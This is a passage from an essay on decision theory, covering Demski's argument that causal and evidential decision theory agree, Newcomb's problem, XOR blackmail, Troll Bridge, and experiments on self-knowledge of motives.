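His main argument, in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, concerns the choices that an agent could make knowingly. Both theories start from one causal graph, of which CDT uses the arrows and EDT only the probabilities. The graph includes a variable D for the agent's choice probabilities, such as "smoke with probability 0.99". Demski assumes that:

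1. Apart from exploration, the agent performs only acts with the highest expected utility by its own theory.
2. Every act has at least a small probability ε.
3. The agent knows D when it calculates the expected utilities.
4. D is the only causal parent of the act, so that once D is fixed, the rest is chance.

Demski calls the third assumption mixed-strategy ratifiability, because the choice must remain acceptable to an agent that knows its own probabilities. He calls the fourth implementability.

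The proof is short. The agent knows D, and D is the act's only parent, so the agent has observed every causal parent of its act. The earlier proof for fully observed parents then gives

P(o | a, D) = P(o | do(a), D).

Both theories therefore assign the same expected utilities at any given D, so a D that is stable under one is stable under the other. The agent doesn't need to know what caused D. However strongly a lesion affected the agent's choice probabilities, the act would give the agent no further evidence about the lesion.

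Suppose someone tells each smoking robot its own smoking rate. At the evidential equilibrium in Demski's original case, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent. A robot that hears "1.5 per cent" knows that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming. Smoking is then worth −90 to it and abstaining −100, so it prefers to smoke, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

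If both types smoked only by chance, 1 per cent of the time, neither a robot's smoking rate nor a single act of smoking would reveal its type. A smoke-lover would then assign −40 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, so it would smoke. The only stable state is the one that CDT produces, in which smoke-lovers smoke except when exploring and the others abstain except when exploring. To reach it, a robot needs only a record of how often it smokes, not access to its utility function.

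With Treutlein's payoffs, EDT and CDT also agree, but on two stable states. If smoke-lovers nearly always smoke, each of them learns its type from its rate and goes on smoking. If every robot smokes only 1 per cent of the time, the rate reveals nothing and the smoke-lovers go on abstaining. So the agreement doesn't ensure that the robots do well. (The bad state is fragile, though, since even a slight difference between the two types' rates would tell an exactly informed robot which type it was.)

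Exact self-knowledge isn't essential. Demski also considers an agent who has ruled out every value of D except those very close to the true one. Suppose the remaining values put each act's probability within a relative 1 per cent of its true level. Smoking could then shift the odds of having the lesion by only about 2 per cent. If she started at even odds, the gap between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain) would be at most 0.01, far below the 0.125 that would deter her.

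A more troubling objection is that EDT might compare choice probabilities instead of acts. Deciding on a high probability of smoking would then be evidence about whatever causes D, and the two theories could disagree again. Demski sees that this would undo his conclusion. He answers that an agent that knows its D can't condition on having a different one, because that would have probability zero. He adds in a note that this reasoning is much too quick. Ahmed similarly proposes that EDT should compare decisions rather than bodily movements, and evidential theorists who accept his proposal have a reason to reject Demski's version of EDT.

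### The cost in Newcomb's problem

By the same argument, a follower of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's choice probabilities but not the outcome of the agent's random exploration. An agent that knows it takes one box 99 per cent of the time is almost sure that the million is there. Taking both boxes is then no evidence that the opaque box is empty, and it earns the agent an extra $1,000. One-boxing is therefore unstable under both theories.

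The stable choice is to take both boxes 99 per cent of the time. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $990 on average. An EDT agent who knew less about herself, and treated her choice as evidence of the prediction, would have taken one box and received the million. Self-knowledge also makes Demski's agent defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, provided the two explore independently.

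This suited Eells, who wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes. It is a drawback for anyone who prefers EDT because its followers leave Newcomb's problem rich. Demski accepts the drawback and thinks agents should handle such problems in other ways, for example by choosing a policy before the prediction is made. That would also give the follower of CDT the million, so Newcomb's problem would no longer be a reason to prefer either theory.

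### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

All these arguments require an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that this makes sense; Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace one source of the doubt to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept. Suppose someone offers the smoker a bet that pays $20 if she smokes. If she hasn't decided yet, she can win the bet by smoking. The offer therefore adds $20 to the value of a cigarette, and her response shows how much she wants the cigarette and the money rather than how likely she thinks she is to smoke.

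In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) holds that someone who is absolutely certain of a proposition no longer regards its negation as a serious possibility. A smoker who was absolutely certain that she would smoke could hardly treat abstaining as an option.

Opponents reply that the betting argument proves too little. Wlodek Rabinowicz concludes only that bets are a poor guide to belief when the bet itself affects the outcome. Alan Hájek also defends probabilities for one's own acts. James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), rejects Levi's account of how to measure belief and argues that agency would be unintelligible if deliberating people had no beliefs about what they would do. He adds that CDT doesn't require such predictions, and that these beliefs don't help justify an act.

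Joyce holds the unusual view that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to what causes those acts, so she can partly make those beliefs true. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. He thinks a rational agent may legitimately ignore, while deliberating, any evidence she has about what she is likely to do.

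Liu and Price argue that this brings Joyce much closer to Levi than either supposed. Joyce and Levi both accept that an agent's relation to her present choice differs from her relation to a fact she is trying to discover. They differ mainly over whether an intention counts as a kind of belief. Liu and Price also point out that whether an agent can have a probability for her own act depends on what one includes in the agent. If a smoker's phone estimated how likely she was to smoke, one could count the smoker and her phone as one agent, which would then have a probability for its own act.

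The robots are in much the same position as the smoker and her phone. A robot's epistemic module can store its smoking rate while its decision module chooses, so Demski's argument can still apply to them despite Levi's objection. For a person, Joyce's permission to ignore evidence may be the greater difficulty. If she may disregard her record of giving in to temptation, she need not treat her choice probabilities as known. Still, she can use that record as evidence about her urges without using it to predict what she will do this time.

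### Can the act depend on nothing else?

Implementability fails if the lesion affects what happens after the agent has settled on its probabilities. In the earlier example, people with the lesion slipped into smoking more often than others, so someone who knew exactly what she had decided would still learn something about the lesion from finding herself with a cigarette. The lesion is then a second parent of the act, and knowing D doesn't screen off the act from the lesion.

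Demski defends the assumption by asking how an agent could learn what causes what. It might try acts at random and see what follows. If something hidden influenced its random choices, it would probably mistake some causes of its acts for effects. He concedes that this defence isn't very strong. Few agents first choose a set of probabilities and then randomise, and an agent would need absurd confidence in its randomising to assume that nothing else affected the result.

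A perfect predictor violates the assumption in another way. If Newcomb's predictor foresees even the random exploration, the contents of the closed box match the act exactly, and knowing D doesn't remove the correlation. EDT recommends taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both. In his third post on the steelman, Demski had proposed that in such cases an agent must treat any event as an effect of its act if learning of that event would change its probability for the act. The full box would count as an effect of taking one box, so CDT would recommend one box too. This restores the agreement only by changing what CDT counts as a cause, and Demski soon found a case in which the change is hard to accept.

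### XOR blackmail

The case is XOR blackmail, the termite letter that Demski had earlier answered by having the homeowner choose a policy in advance. Soares and Levinstein present it, and the wiki entry *termite dilemma* describes it under another name. It is called XOR, or "exclusive or", because the predictor sends the letter only if the homeowner has termites or would pay, but not both. The termites would cost her $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000.

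Suppose there are 10,000 homeowners, and 1 per cent of them have termites whatever they would do about the letter.

| | 100 houses with termites | 9,900 houses without |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 |
| Owners who would refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing |

They lose an average of $10,990 if all of them would pay and $10,000 if all of them would refuse. The $990 difference comes entirely from people whose houses are sound.

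Once the letter has arrived, though, EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays, while a follower of CDT still refuses.

Self-knowledge doesn't help the follower of EDT. Suppose all the owners refuse 99 per cent of the time and pay by random exploration 1 per cent of the time. They know this, and the predictor foresees the exploration too. Letters go to the 99 of the 100 owners with termites who would refuse, and to the 99 of the 9,900 without termites who would pay through exploration. An owner who receives a letter therefore has an even chance of termites, and whether she pays still reveals which group she is in. EDT again assigns −$1,000 to paying and −$1,000,000 to refusing. CDT assigns −$501,000 to paying and −$500,000 to refusing.

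Demski at first couldn't draw a causal graph for this, because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the payment. In *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017) he solved the problem by separating the owner's disposition, meaning what she would do on seeing the letter, from what she actually does. Her disposition and the termites determine whether the letter arrives, and her disposition and the letter determine whether she pays. Disposition is independent of termites among all homeowners, but the predictor's rule links the two perfectly among those who have received a letter.

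The payment thus has two causal parents, and the owner observes only the letter. If she also knew her exact disposition, including the result of any exploration, she would know whether she had termites. But the act her disposition ruled out would then have probability zero, and EDT couldn't assign it a value. The proof about observed parents therefore wouldn't apply.

Demski's rule about effects makes the problem worse here. For someone who has the letter, paying changes the probability of termites, so under that rule the termites would count as an effect of the payment. In Newcomb's problem, he could complain that a perfect predictor unfairly prevents the agent from experimenting, but he didn't find this complaint convincing for XOR blackmail. It seems obvious that a payment today can't have kept termites out of the house last year, even if the owner's own experiments could never show it.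 He edited his earlier post to say he had become much less optimistic about its approach.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* why a case like this matters more to the dispute than Newcomb's problem. They agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since other theories also recommend taking one box there. XOR blackmail separates EDT from both CDT and functional decision theory, because those two recommend refusing to pay.

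### Why Demski changed his mind

Demski kept defending the agreement with other arguments for a time, then gave up the position in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). He had noticed that all his arguments for it assumed that every act has some chance of occurring. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes persuaded him that this assumption could fail.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a perfect predictor simulates the agent facing a small box with $100 and a large one with $1,000, both visibly full. The real agent finds the large box full only if the simulated agent takes the large box alone. An agent who sees two full boxes and trusts the predictor must therefore conclude that it will take only the large one. The probability that it takes both is zero, however much it tries to explore, so it can't learn from experience what would happen if it did.

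Demski thought the natural solution was to let the agent suspect that it was in the simulation. The full boxes it sees might then not be real, and neither act would need to have probability zero. But in the causal graphs of his earlier argument, an agent that observes something becomes certain of it. He concluded that EDT and CDT had seemed to be the same theory partly because he had insisted on describing every problem with such a graph. He hoped to bring both theories close to UDT in a different framework that lets an agent doubt its own situation.

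He later added a note that he no longer endorsed that direction either, though he still stood by most of the post's specific observations. The original theorem still holds under its assumptions. The smoking robots satisfy those assumptions if each robot knows its own smoking rate and no hidden cause interferes with its random exploration.

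## Whether hidden causes of choice occur outside contrived cases

Demski had to remove all introspection from his robots to make EDT and CDT recommend different actions, and he wondered whether such ignorance could arise naturally. A natural example would need a hidden cause that influences the deliberate choice itself, not just whether the agent carries it out. The cause would also have to affect the outcome other than through the act. Even then, the example might not favour CDT, as in the mirrored case.

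### A corrupted calculation

Demski's first candidate is a cosmic ray that hits a computer and changes the output of a decision calculation. No machine can rule this out, and the affected machine may not detect it.

CDT seems to make matters worse here. Suppose that a ray corrupts a machine's calculations on one occasion in a million. A corrupted machine decides to run a certain pump backwards half the time, but a sound one does so only once in a billion occasions. Then

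P(corrupted | reverse) = 0.0000005 / (0.0000005 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.998.

A machine that treated its own decision as evidence would conclude that it was almost certainly faulty, and could shut itself down. Under CDT, it evaluates the reversal using the original one-in-a-million probability of a fault. Demski worries that a machine may protect itself with a rule such as "if I find myself doing something this odd, I have probably been hit", and that CDT may prevent it from treating its decision as evidence, as the rule requires.

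An agent that follows CDT fails to use this evidence only if it comes from the act itself. A machine could run the calculation, record that the result was "reverse the pump", and then choose whether to carry it out. The agent could learn from the recorded result as it would from any other observation. Engineers do something similar when they run a calculation several times and compare the results. Demski recommends this kind of protection and doesn't think that decision theory is the right tool for this problem. If the ray flips the output after the machine has compared its options, the output isn't a deliberate choice.

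### The consistency of the agent's logic

A better candidate is the consistency of the logic an agent reasons with. A logic is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and an agent that reasons by a formal logic relies on this. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Sam Eisenstat suggested to Demski that consistency might therefore be a hidden cause of choice.

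*Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post that credits its results to Eisenstat, presents the idea as a decision problem. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic, a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, and the payoff will be −10. The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I cross, my payoff is x" and takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

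The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I have proved that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would do that only if I had also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. My choice is a finite calculation, so my logic can verify that I cross. It then proves two different payoffs for the same crossing, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does yield −10.

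So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields −10, so it wades through the stream.

An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably avoid a bridge it can't prove is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

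In a second version, which uses probabilities, the agent makes an outright mistake. It now follows EDT but must perform any act to which it has assigned probability zero, a rule meant to stop it from proving in advance what it will do. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. If the agent considers its logic 99.9 per cent likely to be consistent, crossing ought to be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. It refuses to cross anyway, and would still refuse if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

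*Troll Bridge* calls its problem "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency takes the place of the lesion because it would make the agent cross and would also make the troll destroy the bridge. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. If it instead treated consistency as a causal parent of its choice and kept the probability of consistency fixed, as CDT does, it would cross.

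One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. To cross, it would have to prove that crossing was safe, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross. The reply compared the agent to a chess player, who has to work out what a move would lead to before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be insane to play the move, her reasoning may be circular, because her only grounds for thinking the move insane would be that she avoids it.

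Consistency is the strongest candidate so far for a hidden cause that no redesign could expose. But Demski isn't sure that a mathematical fact can be a causal parent of a decision. He also doubted at first that a well-built agent would face the problem, because Eisenstat's probabilistic version conflicted with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. *Troll Bridge* later reported that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

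The connection to the outcome is still contrived, because without a troll who inspects the agent's reasons, the consistency of arithmetic does not affect whether the bridge is safe.

### A mission with an optional check

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* proposed an example that needs neither a troll nor an obviously bad design. An agent may attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, or do nothing for 0. It starts out thinking that success and failure are equally likely. For a cost of 10, it can first run a calculation that will change the probability of success to either 1 or 99 per cent. It would then attempt the mission only if the result was 99. CDT gives

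Check first: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

Try without checking: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450

Do nothing: 0.

The commenter argued that agents following EDT couldn't keep to the sensible policy of always checking. If they all checked, only agents with a favourable result would attempt the mission. Attempting it would then be evidence of a 99 per cent chance of success, so an agent would value attempting it without a check at 89 and skip the check.

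Demski replied that EDT isn't nearly this bad. An EDT agent doesn't wag a dog's tail to make the dog happy, because it has no reason to think a tail it wags itself is a sign of happiness. Similarly, the agent knows that it hasn't run the check, and EDT conditions on everything the agent knows.

Suppose that 100 agents out of 10,000, chosen at random, skip the check and try. Of the 9,900 that check first, 4,950 get a favourable result and try, averaging 89 before the cost of checking. All those who try average about 78, but the 100 who skipped the check average −450. An agent that knows it has skipped the check should use the −450 figure. An EDT agent therefore checks every time, except when it explores.

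The commenter then decided that the example confused two ways of dividing the process into calculation and action, and partly retracted it. The commenter still thought it was a good illustration of roughly how badly designed an agent has to be before the two theories disagree. They would disagree again only if the agent couldn't tell whether it had just run the check.

### What people know about their motives

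People may be badly designed in this respect, as Demski suspected. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that many popular psychological theories allow that people can act on desires they don't know they have.

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When an interviewer suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

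Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) are sceptical about such findings in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers who worked from left to right may have compared each pair with the one before and formed a slight impression of its quality. If so, that impression was the immediate cause of their choice, and they reported it correctly.

The shoppers also differ from the robots in that a robot can't observe its utility function, but a shopper could see which pair was on the right. She just didn't know that this influenced her. The proof about observed causes requires an agent to observe the causes of her choice and have the right conditional probabilities, but not to know how those causes affect her. And position couldn't have been linked to the quality of the stockings, because they were all the same.

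Experiments on "choice blindness" come a little closer. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The team later found a similar result with jams and teas in a supermarket.

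People can detect more of the swaps with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues used an interview technique that guided participants back through the moment of choosing. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps after such an interview, compared with 33 per cent without one.

In these experiments, people make their mistakes after choosing. A woman who defends the wrong photograph may still have known which face she liked when she pointed to it. A smoke-lover has to lack that knowledge before it chooses, while it is comparing options it understands.

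Still, EDT and CDT can disagree about what a person should do even if she knows her own motives fairly well. In the earlier example with an unreliable signal of the urge to smoke, they disagreed whenever the signal's accuracy was between 50 and about 97 per cent. Few people could claim to know their own motives with greater accuracy than this upper limit. But the example also required the hidden urge to be a sign of cancer, and the experiments provide no evidence of such a connection.

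### The dispute over realistic Newcomb problems

Newcomb's predictor supplies the missing connection by basing the payoff on whatever leads people to choose as they do. If a real person could face such a predictor, ordinary gaps in self-knowledge might be enough to make EDT and CDT disagree.

In a passage Neal quotes, Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem "science-fictional" and says that no real person will ever face it. He makes an exception for some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which EDT recommends cooperation and CDT recommends defection, but neither answer is obviously wrong in those cases. José Luis Bermúdez (2018) examined several real-life situations that philosophers had compared with Newcomb's problem and concluded that none was a Newcomb problem. He challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

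The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) put 40 participants in a situation that resembled Newcomb's problem. They told the participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. They also told them that 92 per cent of people who took only the closed box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of people who took both boxes. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took only the closed box.

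The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly classified 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the rule on the same 40 people whose answers they had used to choose it. He also notes that only about a dollar was at stake and that nobody seems to have deliberated for long. Ahmed objects that the participants may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations, in which case the tickle defence would apply to them.

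*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests a better experiment. A participant swallows a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. She can then take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $10, with the money going to a charity of her choice. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the closed box contains $1,000 today only if she took just the closed box then. She has good reason to think that she will choose as she did yesterday, even if she can't tell what made her choose that way. She only has to believe that her choice is predictable, so the experimenter could use actors to convince her that the procedure works.

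### A predictor that uses ordinary statistics

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor who really is accurate. The predictor examines participants when they enter a facility and sorts them into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories. The predictor knows how often people in each category take one box, and uses this to decide whether to fill the closed box. Participants can then think for as long as they like before choosing.

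The predictions don't have to be impressive. If R is the probability that a prediction is right, whichever choice the participant makes, EDT recommends one box when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

that is, when R is above 0.5005. CDT recommends both boxes at any level of accuracy.

Neal gives an example with two categories of people. The first contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members take one box. The second contains the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members take one box. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. He can make both figures about 77 per cent by always predicting one box for the second category and predicting it for the first with probability 0.139.

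To learn the rates, the predictor has to deceive people. He tells trial participants that he is already, say, 70 per cent accurate, and watches what they choose. If he couldn't reach 70 per cent given their choices, he advertises a lower figure to a new group, and repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he advertises. This is a practical version of the consistency test. Neal expects that a stable figure above 0.5005 exists, but grants that only an experiment could settle whether it does.

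Someone who knew the predictor's method and knew she was in the second category would already know that her closed box was full, so her choice would tell her nothing more. Neal therefore has people not know which category they are in, or not know how people in their category usually choose. The first is easy to arrange if the category depends on brain volume or genes. Neither requires him to assume that people can't introspect.

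He also considers a participant who knows her category but not how its members choose. If there are two categories of equal size and the overall accuracy is 70 per cent, the prediction about her is still 70 per cent likely to be right. If her category contains only a fifth of the population, the probability falls to 63 per cent. Neal holds that in a proper Newcomb problem these probabilities must stay close to the overall accuracy, whatever else she knows about herself.

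EDT and CDT can disagree even when this condition is not met. In the least favourable of Neal's numerical examples, the prediction is 77 per cent likely to be right if the participant takes one box, but only 29 per cent likely if she takes both. The closed box is therefore full with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. The difference of 0.056 is worth $56,000 in expectation, far more than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so EDT still recommends taking one box.

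A participant's knowledge of her own decision rule is a greater threat. In the example with 77 per cent accuracy, suppose she already knows she is a committed one-boxer. Her closed box is then 77 per cent likely to be full, even if a whim makes her take both boxes. She values both boxes at $771,000 and the closed box alone at $770,000, so under EDT she should take both. The same problem arose for the followers of EDT in Neal's lesion population. His scenario therefore works best for people who haven't made up their minds about Newcomb's problem or can't predict what they will conclude, and such people are common, unlike Demski's robots.

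Neal doesn't expect anyone to build the facility, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. He thinks it is enough that people can imagine it without assuming anything fantastic.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

The scenario helps CDT only if taking both boxes is the right choice. To make that easier to accept, Neal describes a simpler "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. If most people would take one box, every closed box contains $1,000,000; otherwise, they are all empty. Participants know that either 80 or 20 per cent of people take one box, but not which.

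A participant who considers herself typical will treat her own choice as evidence of what most people do. Under EDT, taking one box therefore has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. But two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, since either everyone finds the million or no one does. The "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing therefore doesn't apply, and Neal thinks taking both is clearly right.

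Neal then returns to individual predictions and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet and family, and in whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because he has seen the church membership lists or the town's bowling scores. A participant can't tell which of these differences influence her choice. Neal argues that if she knew every causal connection, she would do best to take both boxes, just as the smoker does best to smoke. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real.

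This is the dominance argument again, and people who rejected it before may reject it here. Ahmed answers a similar argument by saying that learning the hidden facts changes a person's decision problem. Her choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns those facts, so different acts can be rational before and after.

Neal responds with the version of the problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rules. He supposes that the smoker can pay a small fee to learn whether she has the lesion, and claims that under EDT she would pay and then smoke whatever the result. But with the figures from the worked example she wouldn't pay, provided that paying is no evidence about the lesion. Abstaining without a test is worth −26, while taking the test and then smoking is worth −40 minus the fee. Oddly, under EDT she avoids the information, as did the smoker with the unreliable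 signal.

Neal applies his verdict only to predictions based on statistics. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. A participant then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, choosing only the box in question would cause the predictor to fill it. He argues that CDT therefore also recommends taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect.

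### Causes in the distant past

If determinism is true, every choice has causes that date from before anyone was born, so nobody could observe them by introspection. Ahmed uses this against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, in an example where Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

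P is the proposition that the past state of the world causes Suzie to take Bet 2. She can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

Here the bet is artificial, but the hidden cause is as natural as it could be, and it affects even the most careful deliberation. A causal theorist can reply that Suzie can't win $10 or lose $10, so she shouldn't base her choice on those two of the four outcomes. But the argument for Bet 1 relies on one of those impossible outcomes in each column. Demski's robots ran into similar trouble when they gave weight to a smoke-lover's pleasure in a case where no smoke-lover existed.

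### A disagreement without a hidden cause

Vassend argues that EDT and CDT also differ in ordinary situations unrelated to Newcomb's problem. Suppose someone's computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. She knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, while tinkering would make it less likely.

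Vassend claims that EDT can't accept both reasons if it has to express them as conditional probabilities. To see the difficulty, suppose that the computer will work with probability 0.95 if she leaves it alone and 0.60 if she tinkers, and that she is 70 per cent sure she will leave it alone. Her overall probability that it will work is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845.

Learning that she leaves it alone therefore raises the probability from 0.845 to 0.95, so the first reason is false. (Vassend's own argument doesn't assume that she has probabilities for her acts.) Both reasons are consistent with CDT, which can treat leaving the computer alone as making no intervention, so that the machine behaves as it normally would.

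Vassend illustrates this with a system that works when two parts are in the same state. The first part normally controls the second. Suppose they match 95 per cent of the time and the first part is equally likely to be in either state. Someone who forces the second part into a fixed state breaks the connection, and the parts then match only half the time. She does better to leave the system alone, even though she doesn't know which state either part is in.

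Both theories recommend leaving the computer alone, since 0.95 is higher than 0.60. Vassend thinks EDT still fails, because a theory of rational action should also explain why an act is rational, and because people often have no exact probabilities and have to rely on reasons like these two. An evidential theorist can reply that the owner only needs to compare leaving the computer alone with tinkering with it, which she can do without exact probabilities. The example doesn't depend on a hidden cause of choice, since the owner knows exactly why she leaves the computer alone.
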